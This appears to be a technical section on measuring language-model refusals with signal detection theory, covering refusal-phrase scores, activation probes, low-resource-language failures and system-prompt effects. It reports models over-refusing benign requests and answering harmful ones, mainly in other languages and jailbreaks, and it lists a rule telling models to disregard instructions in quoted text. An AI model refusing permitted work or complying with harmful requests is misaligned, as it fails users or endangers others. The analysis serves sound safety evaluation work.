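Most models have no refuse token, but an evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely a response is to begin with a typical refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a fixed list of openings such as "I cannot", "I apologize" and "It is not ethical", and adds up their probabilities:

P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every opening y on the list

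The probability of each opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the request and the tokens before it. If "I" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "cannot" has probability 0.6 after "I", then "I cannot" contributes 0.30.

The total isn't a probability if the list has overlapping openings. This list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so a response that starts with the longer phrase is counted twice. This can change the order of the scores, and therefore the ROC curve, by raising the scores of requests that tend to trigger the longer phrase. Keeping only the shortest version of each opening avoids the problem.

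A phrase score can register changes that are too small to alter the response and that a yes-or-no label would miss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the score for a question about how hurricanes form as Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained to refuse harmful requests. The score reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the paper reports that the model's general ability and overall response quality held up.

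Some studies compute the refusal score from only the first token of the response. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of tokens that are likely to start a refusal, such as "I", and converts the total P into log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. This conversion leaves the ROC curve unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. The weakness of this method is that "I" can also begin a compliant response, such as "I'd be happy to help".

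*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also has "I" on its list, but adds a second list of tokens that suggest compliance, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". A score that compares the two lists is less likely to count general uncertainty about the first word as a refusal.

These scores need checking against real refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored Llama 3.2 3B by the log-probability of "I can't", including both the straight and the curly apostrophe, and compared the scores with labels for the model's full responses. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts, but the score's AUC was only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

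Unlike the other AUCs in this section, that one is the chance that a request the model refused scores above one it answered, whether or not either was harmful. It is surprisingly low. If 88% of the refused requests had scored above every answered one, the AUC would be at least 0.88. Either many answered requests also had a high probability of "I can't", or the balanced sample contained an unusual mix of refusals.

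### Late refusals and refusals in other words

A score based on openings has the same weaknesses as phrase matching. It is also low when the model begins with a harmless introduction and refuses in the second paragraph.

The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they respond. Their first words may be the same whether they go on to refuse or comply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tried to predict refusals by such models from the start of the reasoning. The text of the first token predicted refusal far less well than the model's internal activations at that point.

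*Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that fixed patterns don't work for the most advanced models because these models refuse in so many ways. On politically sensitive topics, some reply with government propaganda or try to persuade the user of another version of events. The paper uses a language model as a judge instead.

A model may refuse different kinds of request in different words. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gave Gemma 2 9B 20 harmful requests and 20 requests for details such as its system prompt. In the baseline tests, the model refused every harmful request in formal language such as "I cannot". It refused 60% to 65% of the requests for details formally and deflected another 35%. A score based on such phrases would therefore suit the harmful requests but underestimate the model's reluctance to answer the requests for details.

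When the researchers removed features associated with refusing the second kind of request, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% in a test of one layer, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Most of the lost refusals had turned into deflections, so the phrase score alone could make the model seem much more willing to answer than it was.

The ROC curve of a phrase score describes a hypothetical system that refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold T, so it may differ from the model's own curve. An evaluator can calculate the model's actual operating point from its labelled responses and plot it on the same chart. If the point lies well above the curve, the model separates harmful from benign requests better than the score does.

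### Partial AUC at low false-alarm rates

The full AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including ones that no developer would accept. Half of the plot's width covers false-alarm rates of 50% or more, and few people would use a chatbot that refuses half of all benign requests.

The partial AUC is the area under the curve from FA = 0 up to a chosen limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average hit rate over that range. In the example with eight requests, the area up to FA = 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the average hit rate there is 0.5, even though the full AUC is 0.81.

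Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in this region. In the invented example below, detector P's scores are equally spread out for harmful and benign requests, while detector Q's scores are twice as spread out for harmful requests as for benign ones.

| | AUC | H at FA = 0.01 | H at FA = 0.10 | H at FA = 0.50 | Average H up to FA = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
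| Detector Q | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

If the system can refuse only 1% of benign requests, Q catches twice as many harmful requests as P. P is better only at false-alarm rates high enough to make the system unpleasant to use.

The partial AUC requires many benign requests, because few of them have scores in the range it covers. In the refusal-token test, a false-alarm rate of 1% is fewer than four of the 379 benign requests. None of the points that Yi and colleagues took from that test has a false-alarm rate below 0.08. The equal-variance formula, which gives a full AUC of 0.92 for a d' of 2, would fill the gap, but the left end of the curve would then be an assumption.

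### Precision when harmful requests are rare

Unlike H and FA, precision (the share of refused requests that are actually harmful) depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share π of the requests is harmful,

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)FA]

Model A from the first section has H = 0.90, FA = 0.05 and an AUC of 0.98. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so its precision is 90/585, or about 0.15, and the other 85% of its refusals are of benign requests.

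A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for H) as the threshold falls. A common estimate of the area under the curve is the average of the precision values recorded each time the threshold passes a harmful request. In the example with eight requests, these values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. If each benign request is replaced by ten with the same score, the last two values become 3/13 and 4/24, and the average falls to 0.60, while the ROC AUC stays at 13/16.

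Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* tests a detector that uses the internal activations of Llama 3.2 1B to find responses in which the model complied with a harmful request. On a test set of 14 such responses and 226 refusals, the area under the ROC curve was 0.960, but the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.587.

At the threshold she used, accuracy was 0.883 and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.481. Both figures fit only one set of whole numbers, in which the detector caught 13 of the 14 compliant responses and wrongly flagged 27 refusals. Its precision was therefore 13/40, or about 0.33.

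The precision is low in large part because the test has more compliant responses than refusals. With equal numbers of each, the same H and FA would give a precision of 0.89. Xu attributes the low precision to the compliant responses being scattered, with some close to the refusals.

The area under the precision–recall curve also has a different baseline from the AUC. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 on any test, but its precision–recall area is about π, the share of harmful requests, which is 0.06 in Xu's test. For OR-Bench, π is about 0.38 with the hard subset of benign requests and less than 0.01 with the full set. Precision–recall areas from the two OR-Bench sets therefore can't be compared directly, and neither set is likely to match the share of harmful requests in real use. Publishing H and FA at each threshold lets readers calculate precision for whatever share they expect.

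## Comparing what a model detects internally with what it refuses

A phrase score depends on the words that a model is likely to write. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also calculate scores from its activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to choosing the next word. The AUCs of these scores often exceed 0.99, but what they mean depends on what the researchers were trying to separate:

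- harm separation is how well the activations separate harmful requests from benign ones
- refusal prediction is how well the activations separate requests that the model goes on to refuse from requests that it goes on to answer, whether or not they are harmful.

Both differ from refusal discrimination, which is how well the refusals themselves separate harmful from benign requests. The earlier sections measured this with d'.

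A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The refusals of the crude "kill" filter described earlier are easy to predict, but they don't distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest's matched pairs. A model could also recognize harmful requests perfectly without having learned to refuse them.

### Linear readouts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for that token. In Qwen2.5 7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear readout, also called a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

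s(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for benign requests from the average activations for harmful requests. The result is a direction that points from benign to harmful, and s(x) measures how far along it a request lies. Another way is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels.

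The evaluator then scores a new set of requests and builds the ROC curve as before. The requests must be new because a readout with 3,584 weights can usually fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Unlike a trained refusal token, a readout leaves the model unchanged.

### Predicting a model's own refusals

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained logistic readouts for seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Each readout used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse when it always picked the most likely next token. The AUC was between 0.992 and 0.996 for every model.

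These figures measure how well refusals are predicted, not harmful prompts, because the labels came from WildGuard's classifications of the responses. The figures are also slightly inflated, because Howard and colleagues measured the AUC on the same 500 prompts they used to choose the layer.

They also published refusal rates for the same models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts from the same source, WildJailbreak. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates under the equal-variance signal detection model.

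| Model | AUC for predicting refusal | H | FA | d' of refusals | AUC of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.993 | 0.756 | 0.060 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.992 | 0.865 | 0.092 | 2.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.081 | 2.59 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.992 | 0.822 | 0.147 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.996 | 0.850 | 0.117 | 2.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.995 | 0.769 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
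| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.737 | 0.058 | 2.21 | 0.94 |

Llama's refusals are among the easiest to predict, but it answered 263 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and refused 58 of the benign ones. A readout that predicted its refusals perfectly would reproduce all 321 mistakes.

For Qwen2.5, the readout may be detecting little more than the first words of the response. It uses layer 22 of 28, about where "sorry" first becomes the model's top prediction. On another set of harmful prompts, 87 of the model's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

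### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the requests that models get wrong, because only those can show whether an internal signal follows harm or refusal. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using chat templates that add a few special tokens after each request. They compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

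At the last token of the request, the model's activations reflected whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled harmful requests that it refused, and benign requests that it refused mostly resembled benign requests that it answered. At the last token of the template, the activations instead reflected whether the model refused. Leaving out the template's closing tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests, for example from 96% to 59% in Llama 3.

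To test whether these signals affect the model's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other, then added each to the activations. Both made models refuse more benign requests. To distinguish their effects, they followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, where "Certainly" meant yes. On benign requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which suggests that it makes the model more likely to refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

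Training can also change refusals without changing the harm signal much. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests changed little. *HARC* (2026) finds that the gap between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer and is largest in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a similar structure in five model families.

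Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the benign requests that each model had wrongly refused, and 55% to 94% of the harmful ones that the model had wrongly answered. Both groups contain only the models' mistakes, so the models' own refusals would score 0% on them. These percentages don't establish that Latent Guard is more accurate overall, because it may make mistakes on requests that the models handled correctly.

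A fairer comparison sets the readout's threshold so that its false-alarm rate equals the model's, then compares hit rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does this for 15 models and finds that faithful readouts do no better than the models' own behaviour. It also trains classifiers on the text of the requests alone. If these do as well as a readout, the readout's AUC may reflect differences in wording or topic rather than how the model represents harm.

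### Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A readout can separate harmful from benign requests with a high AUC even if the model doesn't use that information. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a readout reached an AUC of 1.00 in Codestral Mamba 7B, a programming model that rarely refuses anything. Amplifying the refusal direction never made the model refuse; its output stayed the same at low strengths and became incoherent at higher ones. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* similarly finds that readouts can detect harmfulness in base models, before the instruction training that strengthens refusal.

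This is unsurprising, since a model needs to represent what a request is about in order to answer it. An activation pattern that separates requests about bomb-making from requests about baking would be useful even to a model with no safety training.

Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention. If removing the direction stops refusals and adding it produces them, the direction affects refusal. But the intervention may change the model's tendency to decline rather than its recognition of harm, so Zhao and colleagues needed an extra question to distinguish the two.

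Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model failed to detect harm or detected it but didn't refuse, either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, notes that an encoding could damage the model's representation of harm or leave it intact and disrupt its use. More or better safety data would help in the first case, while the second would require repairing the link between the representation and refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases with a readout but withdrew the result because the readout didn't meet their standard.

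### Refusals in low-resource languages

Language models often answer harmful requests in Swahili or Amharic that they would refuse in English. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the models still detect harm in these languages but often fail to refuse.

The experiments covered Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English and Japanese, each made up more than 1% of it. Six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each made up less than 0.1%, and the other seven were in between. The test had 572 harmful and 500 benign prompts, translated from English with Google Translate, and GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

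The average hit rate across the three models was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The average false-alarm rate rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.9% in low-resource ones. In the most extreme case, Qwen's d' was 3.8 in English and −0.1 in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the benign ones.

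Moving a threshold can't lower H while raising FA, so these rates suggest that the refusals also became worse at discriminating. However, much of the rise in FA could be judge error. The researchers checked 600 low-resource responses by hand and found that the judge had labelled 32 of 473 non-refusals (6.8%) as refusals. Excluding Yoruba, where the models refused unusually many benign prompts, the average false-alarm rate in low-resource languages was only 6.5%. The judge's instructions also counted garbled responses as non-refusals, so some of the misses may be useless text rather than harmful help.

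#### The harm direction

Aziz and colleagues calculated a harm direction as the difference between the average last-token activations for harmful and benign prompts in the ten high-resource languages. For each model, they chose the layer where removing this direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts the most. Removing it at that layer cut the hit rate in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, which is good evidence that the direction affects refusal.

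They then used the same direction to score prompts in other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest low-resource cases, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it.

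These results show that the models have some information about harm in these languages, as Aziz and colleagues say in the body of the paper. The title makes a stronger claim. An AUC of 0.85 is well above chance, but under the equal-variance model it corresponds to a d' of only 1.47. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly the models' rate in high-resource languages, such a detector would catch about 19% of harmful prompts. A weaker harm signal could therefore account for many of the failures in languages where the AUC is that low.

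The direction may not measure only harm either. In the high-resource languages, the models refused most harmful prompts and answered nearly all benign ones, so the same subtraction captures both harm and refusal. The token position also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template mainly follow refusal. The harmful prompts come from safety test sets and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so differences in topic or style may inflate the AUC.

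#### The intervention and its effect on both errors

Aziz and colleagues next tried to repair the refusals without retraining the models. They used the directions from the ten high-resource languages to compute ten scores and trained a logistic classifier on those scores. For each low-resource language, they added 32 harmful and 32 benign examples to the training data and also used these examples to help set the threshold. The system added the harm direction to the activations if the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed the direction otherwise.

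The table gives each model's averages over the six low-resource languages, before and after the intervention. Both d' and c were calculated separately for each language and then averaged.

| Model | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 2.0 → 2.7 | 0.5 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 1.1 → 1.5 | 1.1 → 0.8 |

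Across the three models, the hit rate (H) rose from 43.9% to 67.2% and the false alarm rate (FA) from 9.9% to 12.7%. d' also increased in all 18 combinations of model and language, so the change wasn't just the effect of a lower threshold, which would also raise both rates. The activations must have contained information that the models' refusals didn't reflect, at least for prompts like these.

The new method raised Youden's J, averaged over the 18 combinations, from 0.340 to 0.545. With the same training data, two existing steering methods averaged 0.336 (CAST, which also steers only some prompts) and 0.068 (AdaSteer, which refused more than half of the benign prompts).

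Llama's J improved only when the classifier's training data included examples in the target language. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, J rose for Qwen and Gemma but fell from 0.266 to 0.190 for Llama. Adding the target-language examples raised Llama's J to 0.415.

#### The remaining misses

The harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse fall into two groups: those the classifier mislabelled as benign, and those it recognized as harmful, where the system added the direction but the model still didn't refuse. Classifier errors made up 94% of Gemma's remaining misses, 50% of Llama's and 32% of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier recognized 84% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, but Qwen still didn't refuse 52% of all the harmful prompts even after the system had added the direction.

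They also measured each prompt's margin, the distance between its classifier score and the threshold. Margins can be compared only within a model because the scores' scales differ between models.

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Benign, newly refused | Benign, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
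| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

In every model, the remaining misses and new false alarms were closer to the threshold on average than the prompts the system handled correctly. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern when errors are caused by overlapping distributions. But overlap can't explain misses where the classifier was right, so "action failure" describes Qwen better than Gemma.

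### Models that predict their own refusals

Most users of commercial models can't inspect the activations, but they can ask a model whether it would refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tests how well four models predict their own refusals. The test has 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests, each in three wordings. The model predicts whether it will refuse and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a new conversation, where it can't see its prediction.

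The signal in this analysis is the model's own refusal, not the harmfulness of the request. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. A model would therefore have a high d' if it helped with every harmful request but one and correctly predicted which one it would refuse.

The table gives the published results, with H and FA calculated back from d' and c.

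| Model | d' | c | H | FA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.985 | 0.091 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.994 | 0.216 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.902 | 0.025 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.846 | 0.084 | 88.9% |

Llama has a much higher d' than GPT-5.2 but lower accuracy, because it predicts too many refusals. Its c of −0.86 describes those predictions and doesn't show that Llama refuses too readily. Llama answered many requests that it had predicted it would refuse.

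The figures for Llama don't quite fit together, though. Its predictions were only 68.7% accurate on requests that it answered in all three wordings, a false-alarm rate of 31.3%. There are too few requests with mixed responses to bring the overall rate down to 21.6%. A false-alarm rate of 31.3% and the model's 98.9% accuracy on requests it consistently refused give a d' of about 2.8 and a c of about −0.9. On these figures, Llama still leans strongly towards predicting refusal, but its d' is well below those of the two Claude models.

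#### Discrimination near the boundary

The study reports that d' falls by 40% to 75% for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. For example, GPT-5.2's d' is 1.78 for requests that it consistently answered and 0.51 for those that it usually answered. But the consistently answered group contains no refusals, so it has no hit rate to measure. The log-linear correction turns zero hits out of zero refusals into a hit rate of 0.5/1, or 0.5, which has a z value of 0. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate for this group was 3.6%, so d' comes to about 1.8, almost exactly the published figure. The 1.78 therefore reflects only the false-alarm rate, and comparing it with 0.51 doesn't measure a loss of discrimination.

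Accuracy does fall near the boundary, from 96.4% to 66.0% for the same two groups. This is less surprising, because a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings must be wrong at least once if its responses to them differ.

#### Strict and lenient labels

The main results count partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changes (80.0% to 79.7%).

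GPT-5.2's accuracy falls by 32 points under the strict definition because it often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. When it predicts a refusal and then refuses partially, the prediction counts as a hit under the lenient definition but a false alarm under the strict one. The size of the fall means that at least 289 of its 900 responses were partial refusals, about four-fifths of the refusals implied by its published rates. The ranking of these two models depends on whether their predictions of refusal cover partial refusals.

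#### Are any requests truly ambiguous?

Each request had only three wordings, with one response to each, so its refusal rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and never between 40% and 60%. The study found at most one request per model in that range, but this does not show that truly ambiguous requests are very rare, as the study concludes. The one exception was a question about explosives that the study describes as a coin flip for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 50% refusal rate requires an even number of responses, so there was presumably an extra response or a missing one.

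If a model has a 50% chance of refusing each wording of a request, it will give mixed responses to 75% of such requests and appear consistent on the rest. GPT-5.2 gave mixed responses to 75 of the 300 requests, the number expected from 100 such requests. The two Claude models did so on 32 to 38 requests and Llama on 18. Some mixed responses may come from differences in wording rather than chance, since a model could reliably refuse one version of a request and reliably answer another.

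Separating the two explanations requires sending the same wording many times. If a model refuses a request half the time, the refusal rate observed in 20 responses would fall between 40% and 60% about 74% of the time.

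## Testing whether a change improved discrimination or moved the threshold

Adding sentences to a system prompt, training a model on extra examples or replacing it with a new version might raise a system's refusal rate from 90% to 95% on harmful requests and from 5% to 10% on benign ones. These rates give d' = 2.93 both before and after the change, while c falls from 0.18 to −0.18. The system refuses more readily but is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Real results are rarely this clear, and an evaluator has to separate a change in d' or c from sampling error.

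### A paired comparison

1. Choose the harmful and benign requests in advance and give the same ones to both versions. Keep the judge and the sampling settings the same too.
2. Label the responses and calculate d' and c for each version.
3. Subtract the old values from the new ones to get Δd' and Δc.
4. Resample the harmful and benign requests separately, with replacement. For each request drawn, use the responses from both versions. Recalculate Δd' and Δc.
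5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each difference as its interval.

Testing both versions on the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are harder than others for both versions. Suppose the example above had 500 requests of each kind. If each version received a different set, the margin of error for Δd' would be ±0.34. If both received the same set, and the new version refused everything the old one did plus 25 more requests of each kind, the margin would be ±0.19. Getting that precision with different sets would take about three times as many requests. The margins for Δc are half as large.

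If the whole interval for Δd' is above zero, discrimination probably improved on requests of this kind. If the interval includes zero, d' may still have changed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that grades building damage from images, instead uses a fixed rule that classifies a change as a pure criterion shift if d' moves by at most 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. In the example, sampling error alone would make an unchanged d' appear to move by more than 0.10 about three times in ten. Requiring the whole interval for Δd' to lie within ±0.10 would be safer but take about 1,900 requests of each kind. Neither rule works if a version refuses every harmful request, because of the ceiling on d'.

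Comparing the responses to each request before and after the change can also help show whether only the threshold moved. Lowering the refusal threshold can turn answers into refusals, but it can't turn refusals into answers. If the 25 extra refusals of harmful requests are the net result of 40 switches to refusing and 15 switches to answering, the change did more than move the threshold, even if d' stayed the same.

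Random sampling also causes switches in both directions, so it helps to run the unchanged system more than once. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same tasks. The model's results were inconsistent on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have held back and 9.6% of those where it should have acted.

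### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth used d' and c to find out what system prompts change. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority:

- **Answer:** answer directly when possible.
- **Refuse:** refuse requests that may enable harm.
- **Clarify:** ask a question when the intent is unclear.
- **Evidence:** answer only with enough information.
- **Hierarchy:** follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones.
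- **Source Isolation:** don't obey instructions inside quoted text.
- **Safe Help:** offer a safe alternative to dangerous help.
- **Transform:** classify or rewrite harmful text without following it.

Each family has three levels of clarity. One vague Refuse prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt describes the requests to refuse, and an explicit prompt with a fallback also describes what to do in other or uncertain cases. With three wordings at each level, there are 72 system prompts in total.

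The ten open-weight models received all 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings, so each combination of prompt family and clarity level gives one d' and one c per model, or 312 pairs of values for the 13 models. They fitted a linear model to each measure, with model identity, prompt family and clarity level as predictors.

The table shows effect sizes as partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

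| Factor | Partial η² for d' | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Mean c was lowest under Refuse prompts (0.302) and highest under Answer prompts (0.553). All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse than under Answer. At the study's average d' of about 2.37, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise H from 74% to 81% and FA from 4% to 7%.

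Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit prompts and 0.363 for prompts with a fallback. Mean d' changed little (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

Prompt family had a significant effect on d'. Answer prompts had a mean of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for Evidence and 2.28 for Clarify, though the direction of these differences varied between models. Partial η² depends on noise as well as effect size, and d' is usually noisier than c, so the raw differences are worth comparing too. Raising d' by 0.21 with c fixed moves z(H) and z(FA) by about 0.1 each, while changing c by 0.25 with d' fixed moves both by 0.25. The prompts therefore affected the criterion more by this measure too.

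It is less certain that clarity itself lowered c. The vague Answer prompts don't mention refusing, but one of the Answer prompts with a fallback includes an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. Most other families add a similar instruction at that level. Some of the fall in c may therefore come from the instruction to refuse rather than from greater clarity.

### How far the system-prompt results can be trusted

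Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests. The 28 requests shared by all models include just eight unsafe ones, so a single request changes H by 12.5 percentage points. This is a serious problem for comparing individual models but a smaller one for the main result. When they repeated the analysis with only the ten open-weight models, partial η² for prompt family was 0.063 on d' and 0.360 on c. With all 13 models and only the 28 shared requests, the values were 0.060 and 0.215.

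The tests compare averages for each condition and don't resample the requests. They show that the prompts had different effects on these requests, but not how much the effects would vary with a different set of requests.

Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% across all the study's test sets, including one on conflicting instructions. These questions count as non-refusals, so if some of them replaced refusals of harmful requests, H would fall even though the model gave no dangerous help in those cases. This could explain the lower d' under Clarify prompts, and perhaps under Evidence prompts, which also encourage questions.

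A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each response without seeing the request. One human rater checked 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the final label on 68.6% of them. Most disagreements were about safe alternatives, where the labels matched in only 5 of 27 cases. The 68.6% figure covers six kinds of response, but d' depends only on whether a response is a refusal. The published list of disagreements implies that the rater and Llama agreed on this for 91 to 95 of the 105 responses, or 87% to 90%. Nobody checked the labels for the open-weight models.

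Gupta and Tanwisuth drew the study's ROC curves from d' without sweeping a threshold, so the curves can't show whether the prompts moved each model along a single curve.

### How unequal variances can mislead

Moving a threshold leaves d' unchanged only if the evidence for harmful and benign requests has the same spread. Harmful requests might have a wider spread if some are blatant and others carefully disguised. For example, the evidence might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for benign requests, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for harmful requests.

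| Threshold | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.748 | 0.159 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The distributions are the same in both rows, but d' is 0.33 higher in the second. With enough requests, this difference would be significant in a paired test, because resampling accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption about the distributions.

The size of the effect depends on s, the standard deviation for benign requests divided by the one for harmful requests. Raising the threshold by one benign standard deviation lowers z(FA) by 1 and z(H) by s. This raises d' by 1 − s and c by (1 + s)/2, so

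Δd' = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] × Δc

In the example, s is 2/3, and d' rises by 0.4 for every unit that c rises.

If the evidence for harmful requests is more spread out, a higher threshold could help explain the higher d' under Answer prompts, which also had the highest c. Evidence prompts had a mean d' 0.21 lower, and their mean c can't be more than 0.25 lower, since no family had a lower mean c than Refuse. For the threshold alone to account for the difference in d', s would have to be 0.41 or less, so the evidence for harmful requests would need to be at least 2.4 times as spread out. If Evidence prompts had an average c, about 0.43, the factor would have to be 16.

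The threshold sweeps in the section on ROC curves gave s = 0.93 for the refusal tokens and 0.43 for RESPECT. At s = 0.93, moving the threshold would account for less than 0.02 of the difference.

The results for clarity don't support this explanation either. Mean c fell by 0.14 from vague prompts to those with a fallback, so d' should have fallen slightly, but it rose by 0.05. Unequal variances may account for part of the advantage of Answer prompts, but probably not all of it. Under this explanation, Refuse prompts should have the lowest mean d', but Gupta and Tanwisuth don't report a mean d' for those prompts.

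### The slope test and d_a

An evaluator who has several operating points for each version can estimate s instead of guessing it. As in the refusal-token sweep, s is the slope of the line in a plot of z(H) against z(FA). Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the same test to factual questions.

If the old and new versions lie on the same line, the change only moved the threshold. If the new version's line is higher, discrimination improved. If the lines cross, the new version discriminates better at some false-alarm rates and worse at others, so which version is better depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept.

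When the slope isn't 1, d_a is a better measure than d'. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives the formula

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × intercept

where the intercept is the value of z(H) at z(FA) = 0. For a single operating point with a known slope, the intercept is z(H) − s × z(FA). In the example, this is 0.667 + 0.667 = 1.333 at the first threshold and 0 + 1.333 = 1.333 at the second. Both rows therefore have d_a = 1.57, and the apparent improvement disappears.

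d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals d' when the spreads are equal. The AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.87 in the example. Calculating the AUC from d' instead would give 0.88 at the first threshold and 0.92 at the second.

Some authors define s as the ratio above and others as its inverse, so the formula for d_a has to match the definition. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* defines s as above, but its formula for d_a is correct only if s is the harmful standard deviation divided by the benign one.

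Often there is only one operating point before the change and one after, which is not enough to estimate each version's slope. But an evaluator can still work out what slope a threshold change would require:

required slope = Δz(H)/Δz(FA)

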